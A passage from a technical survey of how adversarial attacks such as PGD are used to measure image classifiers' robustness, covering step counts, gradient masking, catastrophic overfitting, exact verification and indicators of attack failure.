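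Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) found a similar drop in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*. Their GAIRAT network scored 56.29% under PGD but 32.57% under AutoAttack, while ordinary adversarial training scored 51.16% and 48.57%. They traced the drop to the choice of vulnerable pictures. GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training pictures a weight below 0.2, and they found that the most vulnerable fifth according to PGD differed considerably from the most vulnerable fifth according to C&W.

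Part of that difference may come from the scoring. Gao and colleagues ranked pictures by the probability of the true class for PGD and by the probabilistic margin for C&W, so the two rankings would differ somewhat even if both attacks ended at the same point. The accuracies are harder to explain this way. Gao and colleagues also trained a GAIRAT network with C&W as the training attack, and its accuracy under C&W dropped in the same way.

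These results seem to conflict with the detector of Zhao and colleagues, which used step counts quite successfully, possibly because the detector does not change the network, while GAIRAT changes it in response to the count. Such training can reward a network for slowing PGD down, whether or not its decision boundary has moved further from the images.

### The same labels, different counts

Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, modified PGD slightly by multiplying the network's scores by 10 before the softmax function turned them into probabilities. This lowered GAIRAT's robust accuracy from 53.76% to 43.89%. More steps had not exposed the weakness, since even 200 very small steps of ordinary PGD had barely changed the figure.

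The first accuracy comes from the original paper, and the second from a network that Hitaj and colleagues retrained with the published code. The original results varied by about half a point between training runs, so retraining is unlikely to explain a ten-point drop.

They attribute the effect to gradient masking. The formula for the gradient of the cross-entropy loss suggests how it could work:

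∇L = Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ · (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)

Ordinary PGD pushes the picture towards each wrong class in proportion to that class's probability. If three wrong classes have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, their shares of the push are about 40%, 33% and 27%. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the shares to about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the attack pushes mainly towards the closest rival. If GAIRAT leaves the wrong classes with similar scores, ordinary PGD would waste much of each step on the other classes. The C&W attack, which always targets the closest rival, also did well against GAIRAT.

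Scaling the scores changes no labels, so it changes no minimum perturbations either. Yet about a tenth of the test pictures went from surviving the attack to failing at some step. We could build the factor of 10 into the network's last layer and get a second network that agrees with the first on every picture but has different step counts. For those pictures, the count can't be a property of the classifier's decisions. (With only two classes, there is a single wrong class to pull, and scaling has no effect on the direction of a step unless the gradient rounds to zero.)

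Scaling by 10 had the opposite effect on the other defences. It made PGD-20 weaker against ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. Under the most successful attack on each network, ordinary adversarial training kept 46.08% accuracy and GAIRAT 43.27%, so GAIRAT went from leading by seven points to trailing by nearly three.

Step counts are hard to compare across networks even when the attack settings are identical, because the same settings can produce a strong attack on one network and a weak one on another.

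### How much the step size matters

Published tests of step size mostly report the attack's final success rate instead of step counts, but they still show when a step limit stops an attack too early.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, wanted to know why PGD had been weaker than FGSM in their earlier work on security data. They attacked a small network that separates normal from malicious network traffic, using ten steps and five step sizes. Their score is the average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack. The middle column is calculated from the step size, assuming the attack starts at the original input.

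| Attack | Furthest a value can move, at a budget of 0.30 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.674 |
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |

PGD beats FGSM only when ten steps are enough to cover the budget. Rajhans and Khawarev blame projection for the weakness at small step sizes and treat ten steps of 0.01 as enough for a budget of 0.30, but those steps cover only 0.10. At larger budgets, the attack could not reach most of the allowed region. A tester who recorded steps to failure in that experiment would have counted many inputs as survivors because the attack stopped too early.

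Steps can also be too long. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attacked detectors of AI-generated images. They built each attack on six detectors and tried it on a seventh, and they measured success by how much the seventh detector's ability to rank generated images above real ones fell. These are the results after ten steps:

| Budget | α = 0.01 | α = 0.03 | α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
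| 8/255 (about 0.031) | 64.8% | 57.6% | 40.1% |
| 16/255 (about 0.063) | 69.8% | 78.7% | 73.2% |

At the smaller budget of 8/255, a step of 0.05 is longer than the budget, so the attack cannot make small corrections. At 32/255, steps of 0.03 and 0.05 did about equally well. In all three cases, the best step size tested was between a third and a half of the budget. Going from 10 to 30 steps changed the success rate of the chosen settings by at most 4.6 points, while a poor step size at 8/255 lowered it by much more. These results may not carry over to white-box tests, because the attack had no access to the detector it was tested against.

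Step size and number of steps need separate tests. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) kept the budget at 0.03 and compared 10 steps of 0.003 with 20 steps of 0.0075. The second setting produced the largest drops in accuracy for two of the networks in attacks without access to their weights. Because the step size and the number of steps both changed, the comparison can't separate their effects. Also, an attack with 10 steps of 0.003 can reach the edge of the budget only on its last step.

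### What a fair comparison would need

The linear example shows how many settings two studies must share before their counts can agree. All of these counts describe the same input and the same classifier, with a minimum perturbation of 0.045:

| Attack | Steps to failure |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.06, α = 0.01, clean start | 5 |
| The same, with the first step numbered 0 | 4 |
| The same, with a random start | 6 or 7 |
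| ε = 0.06, α = 0.02, clean start | 3 |
| ε = 0.08, α = ε/4, clean start | 3 |
| ε = 0.16, α = ε/4, clean start | 2 |

The last two rows matter because many papers set the step size as a fraction of the budget. A larger budget then lowers the count, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Step counts from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same norm, budget, absolute step size, pixel scale, loss, kind of starting point, number of restarts and momentum rule. Auto-PGD changes its step size during the run, so its counts can't be compared with those of ordinary PGD.

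Matching all of this makes step counts comparable as measurements, but the scaling result shows that they could still reflect how well the attack suits each network.

A better experiment would extend the test suggested earlier, in which the networks have equal success rates at the same budget. The tester would measure those rates with a strong pool of attacks and estimate the minimum perturbation of every flipped input with an attack such as FMN. They would then compare step counts only between inputs with about the same minimum perturbation, and repeat the comparison with other step sizes, starting points and losses, and with the scores multiplied by constants such as 0.1 and 10.

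If defences no longer differ in step count once their minimum perturbations match, the count was a rough measure of distance, and the tester should report the distance instead. If the differences remain but the order of the defences changes with the step size or the scale of the scores, the count describes the attack. The count would show something about a defence that its minimum perturbations don't only if the attack keeps needing more steps against that defence under all these variations. The tester could then check whether a different kind of attack also needs more effort against the same defence, for example whether Square Attack needs more queries.

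None of the studies above ran this test. Durgule compared counts at a single budget and step size, and the work on GAIRAT compared the accuracies of the trained networks.

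## When a low success rate means the attack failed

If PGD flips only a tenth of a classifier's correct labels, the classifier may be robust, or PGD may have searched badly. GAIRAT's high robustness score came from a bad search, since rescaling the network's outputs was enough to let PGD flip the labels of another tenth of the test pictures.

Gradient masking is a common reason for a poor search. Adversarial inputs exist within the budget, but the model's gradients don't help the attack find them, so PGD follows the gradients to images that the model still classifies correctly.

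### Defences that hide their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR machine-learning conference. The papers proposing these defences argued that they would withstand white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven masked their gradients by design, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training, including the version by Mądry and colleagues, and the new attacks did not refute the robustness claimed for either.

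Gradients are "shattered" when some part of the computation has no derivative, or a misleading one. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each colour value with a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the string unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues solved this problem with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the scores, but when it computes the gradient, it replaces the part that has no useful derivative with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a defence only cleans up the picture slightly, the attack can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

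On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%. An attack using BPDA reduced it to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network weaker.

Other defences make random choices while they classify, which makes any single gradient unreliable. The attack can average the gradient over many random draws.

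The remaining form of masking comes from very long computations. Some defences repeatedly adjust the picture in a loop before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps together, so the gradient can vanish or explode. A hundred factors of one half multiply to about 10⁻³⁰, while factors above one can make the product enormous. An attacker can avoid differentiating the loop by describing the picture with different variables, chosen so that the loop leaves the picture unchanged. BPDA can also work. It cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which moves each picture towards more probable ones, from a reported 46% to 9%.

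### Comparing two attacks

Most tests for gradient masking compare the success rates of two attacks, one of which can do everything the other can and more. If the stronger attack succeeds less often, it has missed adversarial inputs that the weaker one found. Athalye and colleagues listed several such comparisons as warning signs, and Carlini and colleagues recommend them as routine sanity tests.

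PGD should flip more labels than FGSM, because it searches a region that includes FGSM's result and can correct its direction on the way. If FGSM flips more, PGD has probably got stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss. The result may only mean that PGD was set up badly. In the network-traffic experiment described earlier, FGSM won because ten steps of 0.01 can't cover a budget of 0.30. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step for a single input. In a working attack, the loss should rise at most steps. If it keeps falling, a smaller step size may help.

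The success rate should also rise with the budget. Every picture within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so a larger budget can only add adversarial inputs. If the rate falls or stays flat, the attack may be missing the new ones. But the rate has to level off once the attack succeeds on nearly every input, as it did on the medical-image classifiers. It can also level off if the tester keeps the step size and number of steps fixed, because the attack may then no longer reach the edge of the allowed region. FGSM's success rate can fall even on a classifier with useful gradients, because it tries only one picture per budget, and that picture is different at 16/255 than at 8/255.

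A success rate below 100% with no limit on the change, as with the BB attack in AttackBench, is another warning sign, because an attacker could swap the picture for one from another class. A large limit can also reveal the problem. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 in the max norm makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, and that at 0.5 no classifier can do better than guessing, because any picture can become plain grey. The cause may be harmless, such as too few steps to travel that far, and an attack that fails far from the original picture may still work well at 8/255.

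An attacker who has a network's weights can ignore them, so white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, should do at least as well as attacks that don't. The original evaluation of the thermometer defence showed the opposite, before anyone had broken the defence. The defended network kept 80% accuracy under the white-box attack, but only 67% on images made to fool an ordinary adversarially trained network.

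Small gaps of this kind are harder to interpret because one attack may have used more computation than the other. Square Attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network by about one percentage point more than the gradient attacks did, which could be due to slight gradient masking or just to thousands of extra queries. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks input by input. Very few images should be ones that only the gradient-free attack causes the network to misclassify, and it's worth checking what those images have in common.

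Random search is the crudest way to check for a failed attack. If PGD finds no adversarial example around a picture but at least one of 100,000 random points there is adversarial, PGD needs fixing.

A defence can pass all these tests and still be weak. Many gradient-free attacks need the network's scores, so a defence that thresholds the scores can stop them too. Randomised networks also hinder these attacks. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend adding an attack that uses only the predicted label. They describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient.

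### Catastrophic overfitting

Networks can also learn to mask their gradients without anyone intending it. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because it computes a new gradient for every attack step, whereas FGSM needs only one. Training on FGSM inputs saves most of that time, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting, where the network resists FGSM but PGD succeeds on almost every input.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 and tested them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

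| Inputs used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original picture, step of 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The two networks at zero perform normally on unaltered pictures, but both trained almost entirely on pictures at the corners of the allowed region. A colour value that starts at the original and moves by 8/255 ends exactly at the edge of its allowed range. A value that starts anywhere in the range and moves by 16/255, the range's full width, also ends at the edge. With a random start and a shorter step, many values stop inside the range, so the training pictures are more varied.

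The network can then reduce its training loss by making those corners harmless, without moving the decision boundary away from the rest of the region. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, where a network gives a fixed answer whenever a trigger pattern appears. For attacked pictures of the same class, networks trained on FGSM inputs gave much more similar predictions than networks trained on PGD inputs. This is consistent with a network that classifies using the perturbation itself.

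Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that FGSM training can overfit catastrophically even with a random step. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that encourages the gradient at an image to point the same way as the gradient at a randomly perturbed copy. It prevents this overfitting but slows training.

The starting weights also affect whether fast adversarial training is stable. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with FGSM on Caltech256 collapsed at a budget of eight pixel levels. A pretrained transformer stayed stable at budgets below 16 or 24 levels, depending on which weights the researchers fine-tuned. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still calls catastrophic overfitting a central obstacle for fast adversarial training.

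Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a collapse in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM. Within one pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5%. In another run, Pan saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks fell from 0.82 to zero (1 means the same direction). FGSM was still running in every batch, but it no longer moved images in a useful direction.

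Training didn't reverse the drift because the drift barely changed the training loss. Pan tested points on the straight line between the collapsed weights and a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust. Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy under PGD-10 dropped by 69–77% of its value.

A tester relying on the FGSM success rate would have missed the collapse, since the rate stayed low throughout. A short PGD run would have misled the tester, because accuracy under three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% as the network collapsed. Three such steps from a clean start can't cover a budget of 8/255, but that doesn't explain why accuracy rose.

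The usual check, comparing FGSM with PGD, wouldn't have caught the problem either, because PGD still succeeded more often. A large gap between the success rates of short and long attacks is the useful warning sign. On Mądry and colleagues' network, seven steps flipped about nine-tenths as many labels as twenty did. On Pan's collapsed network, three steps flipped few labels and ten flipped nearly all of them. A plot of success rate against steps would have shown this gap at once.

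The median step count alone would have misled the tester. If Pan's two PGD attacks used the same step size, most inputs on the collapsed network first failed somewhere between steps 4 and 10. Durgule's ordinary network almost always failed at step 1. Someone who took late failure as a sign of resistance would conclude that the collapsed network had some resistance, when it had only learned to misdirect the attack's first few steps.

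The earliest sign was a fall in the agreement between the FGSM and PGD directions, from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robust accuracy dropped. A check once per epoch would miss this. Pan's safeguard resets the weights to their running average after PGD-10 accuracy drops. Combined with extra loss terms that keep the average robust, the reset prevented the collapse in every run. It failed with plain FGSM training because the average drifted too.

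Pan suggests that masking can arise when a network raises its margins without changing any labels. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so the loss surface becomes almost flat and attacks with few steps stall. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so small gradients alone shouldn't slow it down. The signs must also have become less reliable for finding adversarial examples, as suggested by the fact that the two attacks no longer agree.

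### Attack failures on ordinary networks

Large margins can also make attacks fail on undefended networks. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (Lee and Chandrakasan, 2020) identifies three reasons why FGSM and PGD fail on conventionally trained networks and proposes a correction for each.

One reason an attack can fail is the rounding problem described earlier, which makes the gradient inaccurate when the loss is close to zero. Lee and Chandrakasan's correction computes the loss for the second most likely class instead of the true one. That loss is large, so its gradient is accurate, and the attack moves the picture towards that class.

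An attack can also fail because the gradient describes only the parts of the network that are active at the current picture. A ReLU, the most common unit in these networks, outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. When the picture moves, some units switch on or off, and the old gradient no longer applies. On one CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and changed 20.6% of the choices in the max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small area. The correction, a form of BPDA, computes the gradient using smooth versions of ReLU and max-pooling.

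Finally, some kinds of training increase the number of steps an attack needs. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a network with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, and kept increasing the penalty's strength during training. Under five steps of PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5, the network kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without weight decay. After 100 steps, the network trained with weight decay kept less than 0.1%.

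The obvious correction is to run more steps. Lee and Chandrakasan also tried starting PGD in a direction where the gradient changes quickly. They take a random direction d of length 1, compare the gradient g at the picture with the gradient a short distance δ away, and start in the direction of the difference:

u = (g(x + δd) − g(x)) / ‖g(x + δd) − g(x)‖

This uses two gradient computations, leaving three ordinary steps out of five. It reduced accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and a related method called BFGS reduced it to 3.60%.

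In these cases, the corrections made a large difference to at least one attack. The first four rows use a max-norm budget of 4/255.

| Cause | Network and attack | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss near zero | CIFAR-10, FGSM | 28.66% | 9.93% |
| Loss near zero | CIFAR-10, PGD | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| Switching units | SVHN, FGSM | 49.74% | 39.69% |
| Switching units | SVHN, PGD | 4.06% | 3.79% |
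| More steps needed | CIFAR-10, PGD with five gradient computations | 7.11% | 3.60% |

Switching affects PGD less because its small steps switch fewer units at a time.

A high step count can reflect a poor starting point for the attack as well as the network's resistance. The weight-decay network's training did make PGD slower, but about half of its apparent advantage disappeared when PGD began from a better starting point, with no extra gradient computations.

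Uncorrected attacks can also lead to wrong conclusions about network design. Under PGD with an L2 budget of 1.0, making a network sixteen times wider seemed to add 10.14 points of robust accuracy. Correcting the attack for near-zero loss and switching reduced the gain to 0.41 points. An adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell much less after correction, from 65.58% to 64.82% under PGD at 4/255, so little of its measured robustness came from these failures.

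### Comparing PGD with exact answers

For small networks, a program can work out which inputs have an adversarial example within the budget, which makes it possible to count how many PGD misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned the question into a set of linear inequalities with some yes-or-no variables. If a ReLU has input v and output r, and v must lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, they write:

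r ≥ 0,  r ≥ v,  r ≤ u·a,  r ≤ v − l·(1 − a)

The variable a is either 0 or 1. The inequalities force r to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal v when a is 1, which are the two states of a ReLU. A solver then searches for an allowed picture on which some wrong class outscores the true one, and either finds one or proves that none exists.

The number of possible on-off patterns doubles with each added ReLU, but within a small perturbation budget most ReLUs can't switch. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, only about 121 per picture could switch at a budget of 0.1, and the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per picture.

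Tjeng and colleagues obtained exact results for four MNIST networks of the same design. Each network was trained with a robust loss, which uses a provable bound, at the budget shown in its row of the table below. The table's figures are calculated from the error rates Tjeng and colleagues report.

| Budget | PGD's success rate | True success rate | Share of vulnerable inputs that PGD found |
|---|---|---|---|
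| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 6.7% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 12.8% | 16.2% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 17.7% | 30.9% | 57% |

At 0.4, a tester who relied on PGD would report a robust accuracy of 60.78%, when the true figure is 51.02%.

Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable pictures by minimum perturbation and ran PGD on each from a single random start. PGD found nearly all the adversarial examples when the minimum perturbation was small, but its success fell sharply as the minimum approached ε. Their explanation is that PGD succeeds only if it starts at a point from which the gradient leads to an adversarial picture. When the minimum perturbation is only just below ε, adversarial pictures may fill only a small part of the allowed region, near its edge, and few starting points may lead there. Distance alone can't explain the drop, because PGD would still find these pictures on a linear classifier.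 At the same minimum perturbation, PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger budgets.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could be trained to look robust by moving as many minimum perturbations as possible to just inside ε. Also testing at slightly larger budgets should make this easier to notice, since PGD would have more room to find the adversarial examples.

Lee and Chandrakasan used the same exact method to see how much of PGD's error their corrections remove. On an MNIST network at a budget of 0.4, the true robust accuracy was 52.40%. PGD measured 54.96% and corrected PGD 54.09%, which closed about a third of the gap. On a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, PGD measured 23.49% and corrected PGD 22.86%, with a proven minimum of 22.40%. The corrections explain only some of PGD's misses.

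This kind of check is not feasible for most networks. Tjeng and colleagues' solver took an average of 136 seconds per picture on an adversarially trained network the same size as the one above, and it ran out of time on some pictures. Like the proofs described earlier, the exact results come mainly from networks trained to make them possible.

### Indicators of attack failure

When no exact answer is available, testers can look for faults in the attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) defines six indicators of such faults, each linked to a fix. Pintor and colleagues wanted to automate the search because written advice had not been enough. After Carlini and colleagues published their checklist, other researchers found 13 newer defences whose robustness had been overestimated.

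| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points very close to the picture | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack flipped the label at some step but returned a later picture with the correct label | Return the best picture found |
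| Incomplete optimisation | Over the last ten steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range | Change the step size or add steps |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in network but not the real defence | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues found the silent success bug in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. Recording steps to failure avoids the bug because the count depends on when the classifier first gives a wrong label, even if it labels the attack's final image correctly.

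They tested the indicators on seven defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong, using 100 pictures for each. They repeated the original attack, checked which indicators fired, and applied the fixes.

| Defence | Main problem with the original attack | Accuracy under original attack | Accuracy after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients too small to compute | 95% | 1% |
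| k-Winners-Take-All | Very noisy loss | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | Random changes to the input | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten steps of PGD | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Tiny gradients and slow progress | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Slow progress, and pictures stuck in a "reject" class | 75% | 3% |

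Every defence in the table triggered at least one indicator. Two networks with sound evaluations, one undefended and one adversarially trained, triggered none.

Switching to a better standard attack would have caught only some of these errors. Auto-PGD with the DLR loss broke defensive distillation completely but left 68% accuracy on Turning a Weakness into a Strength. With the cross-entropy loss, it left 99% accuracy on defensive distillation and 3% on Turning a Weakness into a Strength. A tester can use the indicators to detect that one of these runs went wrong without having the other for comparison.

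This is good evidence that the indicators detect known faults. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because only two networks served as controls. Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six more recent defences, five of them listed on RobustBench, and the unconstrained-failure indicator fired for all six. They removed the budget limit for ten pictures per defence, and the attack still failed on two to ten of them, depending on the defence.

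Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which seems too strong. One failure in ten pictures is enough to trigger the alarm, and the attack may have got stuck far outside the 8/255 region that the reported accuracy describes. They also don't report a corrected attack that lowered any of the six accuracies. The alarms are a good reason to try other losses on these networks, but they don't show that the reported accuracies are wrong.

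## How many steps make a success rate trustworthy

An attack may also fail because the tester stopped it too early. The tester can check by running it for more steps. If the success rate keeps rising, the earlier figure was too low. Once further steps cause no more misclassifications, the attack has converged.

### Running the attack for longer

Carlini and colleagues advise plotting the success rate against the number of steps until the curve levels off. Attacks usually need more steps when the perturbation budget is larger and fewer when the step size is larger. For CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and steps of one pixel level, they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they cite one case that took a million. They can think of few realistic attackers who could compute 100 steps but not 1,000, so a tester has little reason to stop at 100 while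 the curve is still rising.

Ten steps can be enough for one network and far too few for another. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an L2 budget of 0.25 on networks that classify images into 100 ImageNet classes. The success rates here are one minus the survival rates they report.

| Network | Success rate, 10 steps | Success rate, 100 steps |
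|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 51.6% | 77.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 60.2% | 61.9% |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 26.0% | 44.3% |
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 18.4% | 19.5% |

ConvNeXt-Tiny looks more robust than ResNet-18 by 8.6 points after 10 steps, but it is less robust by 16 points after 100. The 10-step column gives no sign of this reversal, and with roughly 900 pictures per network, sampling error is too small to explain it.

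The success rate is a better guide than the average loss to whether an attack has run for enough steps, because the loss can level off while a few inputs are still about to fail. Durgule chose 20 steps for the Fashion-MNIST networks on the weaker evidence that the loss had levelled off by then.

### Adversarial logit pairing

A defence from 2018 shows how much can depend on the step limit. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a term to the loss used in adversarial training. The term penalises the network for giving a picture x and its attacked version x′ different scores:

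training loss = adversarial training loss + c · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

Here z is the list of scores and c sets the strength of the penalty. On ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, they reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack. Their version of ordinary adversarial training had 3.9%, and the best earlier defence 1.5%. Each attack aimed at one chosen wrong class and took at most ten steps of up to 2/255. Ten such steps can move a value by 20/255, enough to reach the edge of the allowed region, but the attack still needed more steps.

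Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, began with the evaluation code that came with the defence. Increasing the number of attack steps from the default 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. With random target classes, the attack made the network assign the target class to 98.6% of images, and the network still labelled 0.6% correctly. An untargeted attack succeeded 99.9% of the time.

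PGD generally needed more steps to converge on this network than on an ordinary one, but at 16/255 both ended with almost no accuracy, so the defence had made the search longer without removing the adversarial examples. Plots of the loss around test pictures suggest that the search took longer because the loss surface was sometimes bumpier, with a dip close to the original picture, which makes it harder for PGD to climb.

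Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their figures came from models they had not released, so the 27.9% and the 0.6% may describe different networks. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, avoided this problem by running weak and strong attacks on the same network, another of the released models, fine-tuned for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of smaller images. At a budget of 16/255, its accuracy was 31.8% after 10 steps of 2/255, 10.0% after 400 steps of 4/255, and 3.6% with 100 restarts of the longer attack.

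### Forty-two encoders at 10 and 200 steps

Long attacks take a lot of compute, so it would help if a short attack could show which networks need a long one. Huang and colleagues looked for a sign of this in 42 pretrained vision encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of features. They froze the encoders' weights and trained only a final linear layer, which turns the features into scores for the 100 classes.

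They attacked each network with PGD-10 and PGD-200 at an L2 budget of 0.25, using the same 994 images. They ran each attack five times at each of two step sizes, ε/4 and ε/10, and kept the strongest result. They report survival, the share of inputs classified correctly before the attack that withstand it. Their attack lowers the true class's lead over a single rival, the class with the second-highest score on the original image. An input survives if the true class still beats that rival, so it can count as surviving even if a third class scores highest. When they repeated the analysis with all the classes, the main result hardly changed.

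The vision transformer ViT-B/16 had one of the largest drops:

| Steps | Survival | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.1% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 17.4% | 82.6% |
| 200 | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| 500 | 5.9% | 94.1% |

The 50-step figure comes from a slightly different set of images and ten runs per step size. PGD-10 found fewer than half as many failures as PGD-200 did. Between 10 and 200 steps, survival fell by only 2.0 points for DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, but by at least 20 points for 17 of the 42 encoders.

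The longer attack raised the computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours. The paper's main text gives these figures for the whole pool, but an appendix describes them as a range of times per encoder. The first reading seems more likely, because the time grew 19-fold and the number of steps grew 20-fold.

To find a warning sign, Huang and colleagues split the margin that remains after an attack into parts. For one picture, let M be the true class's lead over the rival before the attack. Let P be the drop in that lead that the best full-budget step would cause if the network were linear. In L2, P is ε times the length of the lead's gradient, and in the max norm it is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. Let D₁ be the drop that this single step really causes, and Dₖ the largest drop that PGD-k finds, with the single step included among its candidates. Then:

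λ = M / P,  κ = (P − D₁) / P,  ρ = (Dₖ − D₁) / P

λ is the original lead, measured in units of P. κ is the amount by which the single step falls short of the linear prediction. ρ, which they call drift, is the extra margin that PGD removes beyond the single step. **This κ is not a step count**, and λ also has a different meaning from the one it has in GAIRAT.

The lead that remains after the attack is M − Dₖ. Subtracting P and adding it back, and doing the same with D₁, changes nothing:

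M − Dₖ = M − P + (P − D₁) − (Dₖ − D₁)

Dividing both sides by P, and writing m for the remaining lead in the new units, gives their identity:

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ

The final lead, m, is the original lead minus the drop predicted by the linear approximation, plus the part of that drop that the single step did not produce, minus any further drop from PGD. The attack fails on the image if m is above zero.

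Two imaginary pictures show what the survival rate leaves out.

| | M | P | D₁ | D₁₀ | λ | κ | ρ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 3 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Picture B | 3 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Pictures A and B are both still classified correctly after ten steps, with the same lead. On picture B, the single step produced nearly all of the drop. On picture A, PGD doubled the single step's drop, so more steps may well increase it further. If 200 steps raised A's drop to 3.2, ρ would rise to 1.0, m would fall to −0.1, and the attack would succeed.

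The number of steps doesn't affect λ or κ, so a longer attack can lower survival only by raising ρ. Encoders with a high ρ after ten steps also tended to have the largest increases later. Huang and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is +1 when two orderings agree and near zero when they are unrelated. Across the 42 encoders, the median ρ after ten steps had a rank correlation of +0.811 with the loss of survival between 10 and 200 steps. The correlation for the survival rate after ten steps was −0.006, so that rate didn't help predict the loss. The survival rate counts the pictures with a positive m and doesn't distinguish between pictures like A and B.

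A high ρ seems to mark places where PGD gains by turning away from its first direction. In 600 saved attacks, ρ had a correlation of +0.982 with the gain from sideways movement. A follow-up on five of the encoders tracked pictures that had survived 200 steps. Of the 283 pictures with both κ and ρ above 0.7, 79 failed within 500 steps, compared with none of the 478 with both below 0.3.

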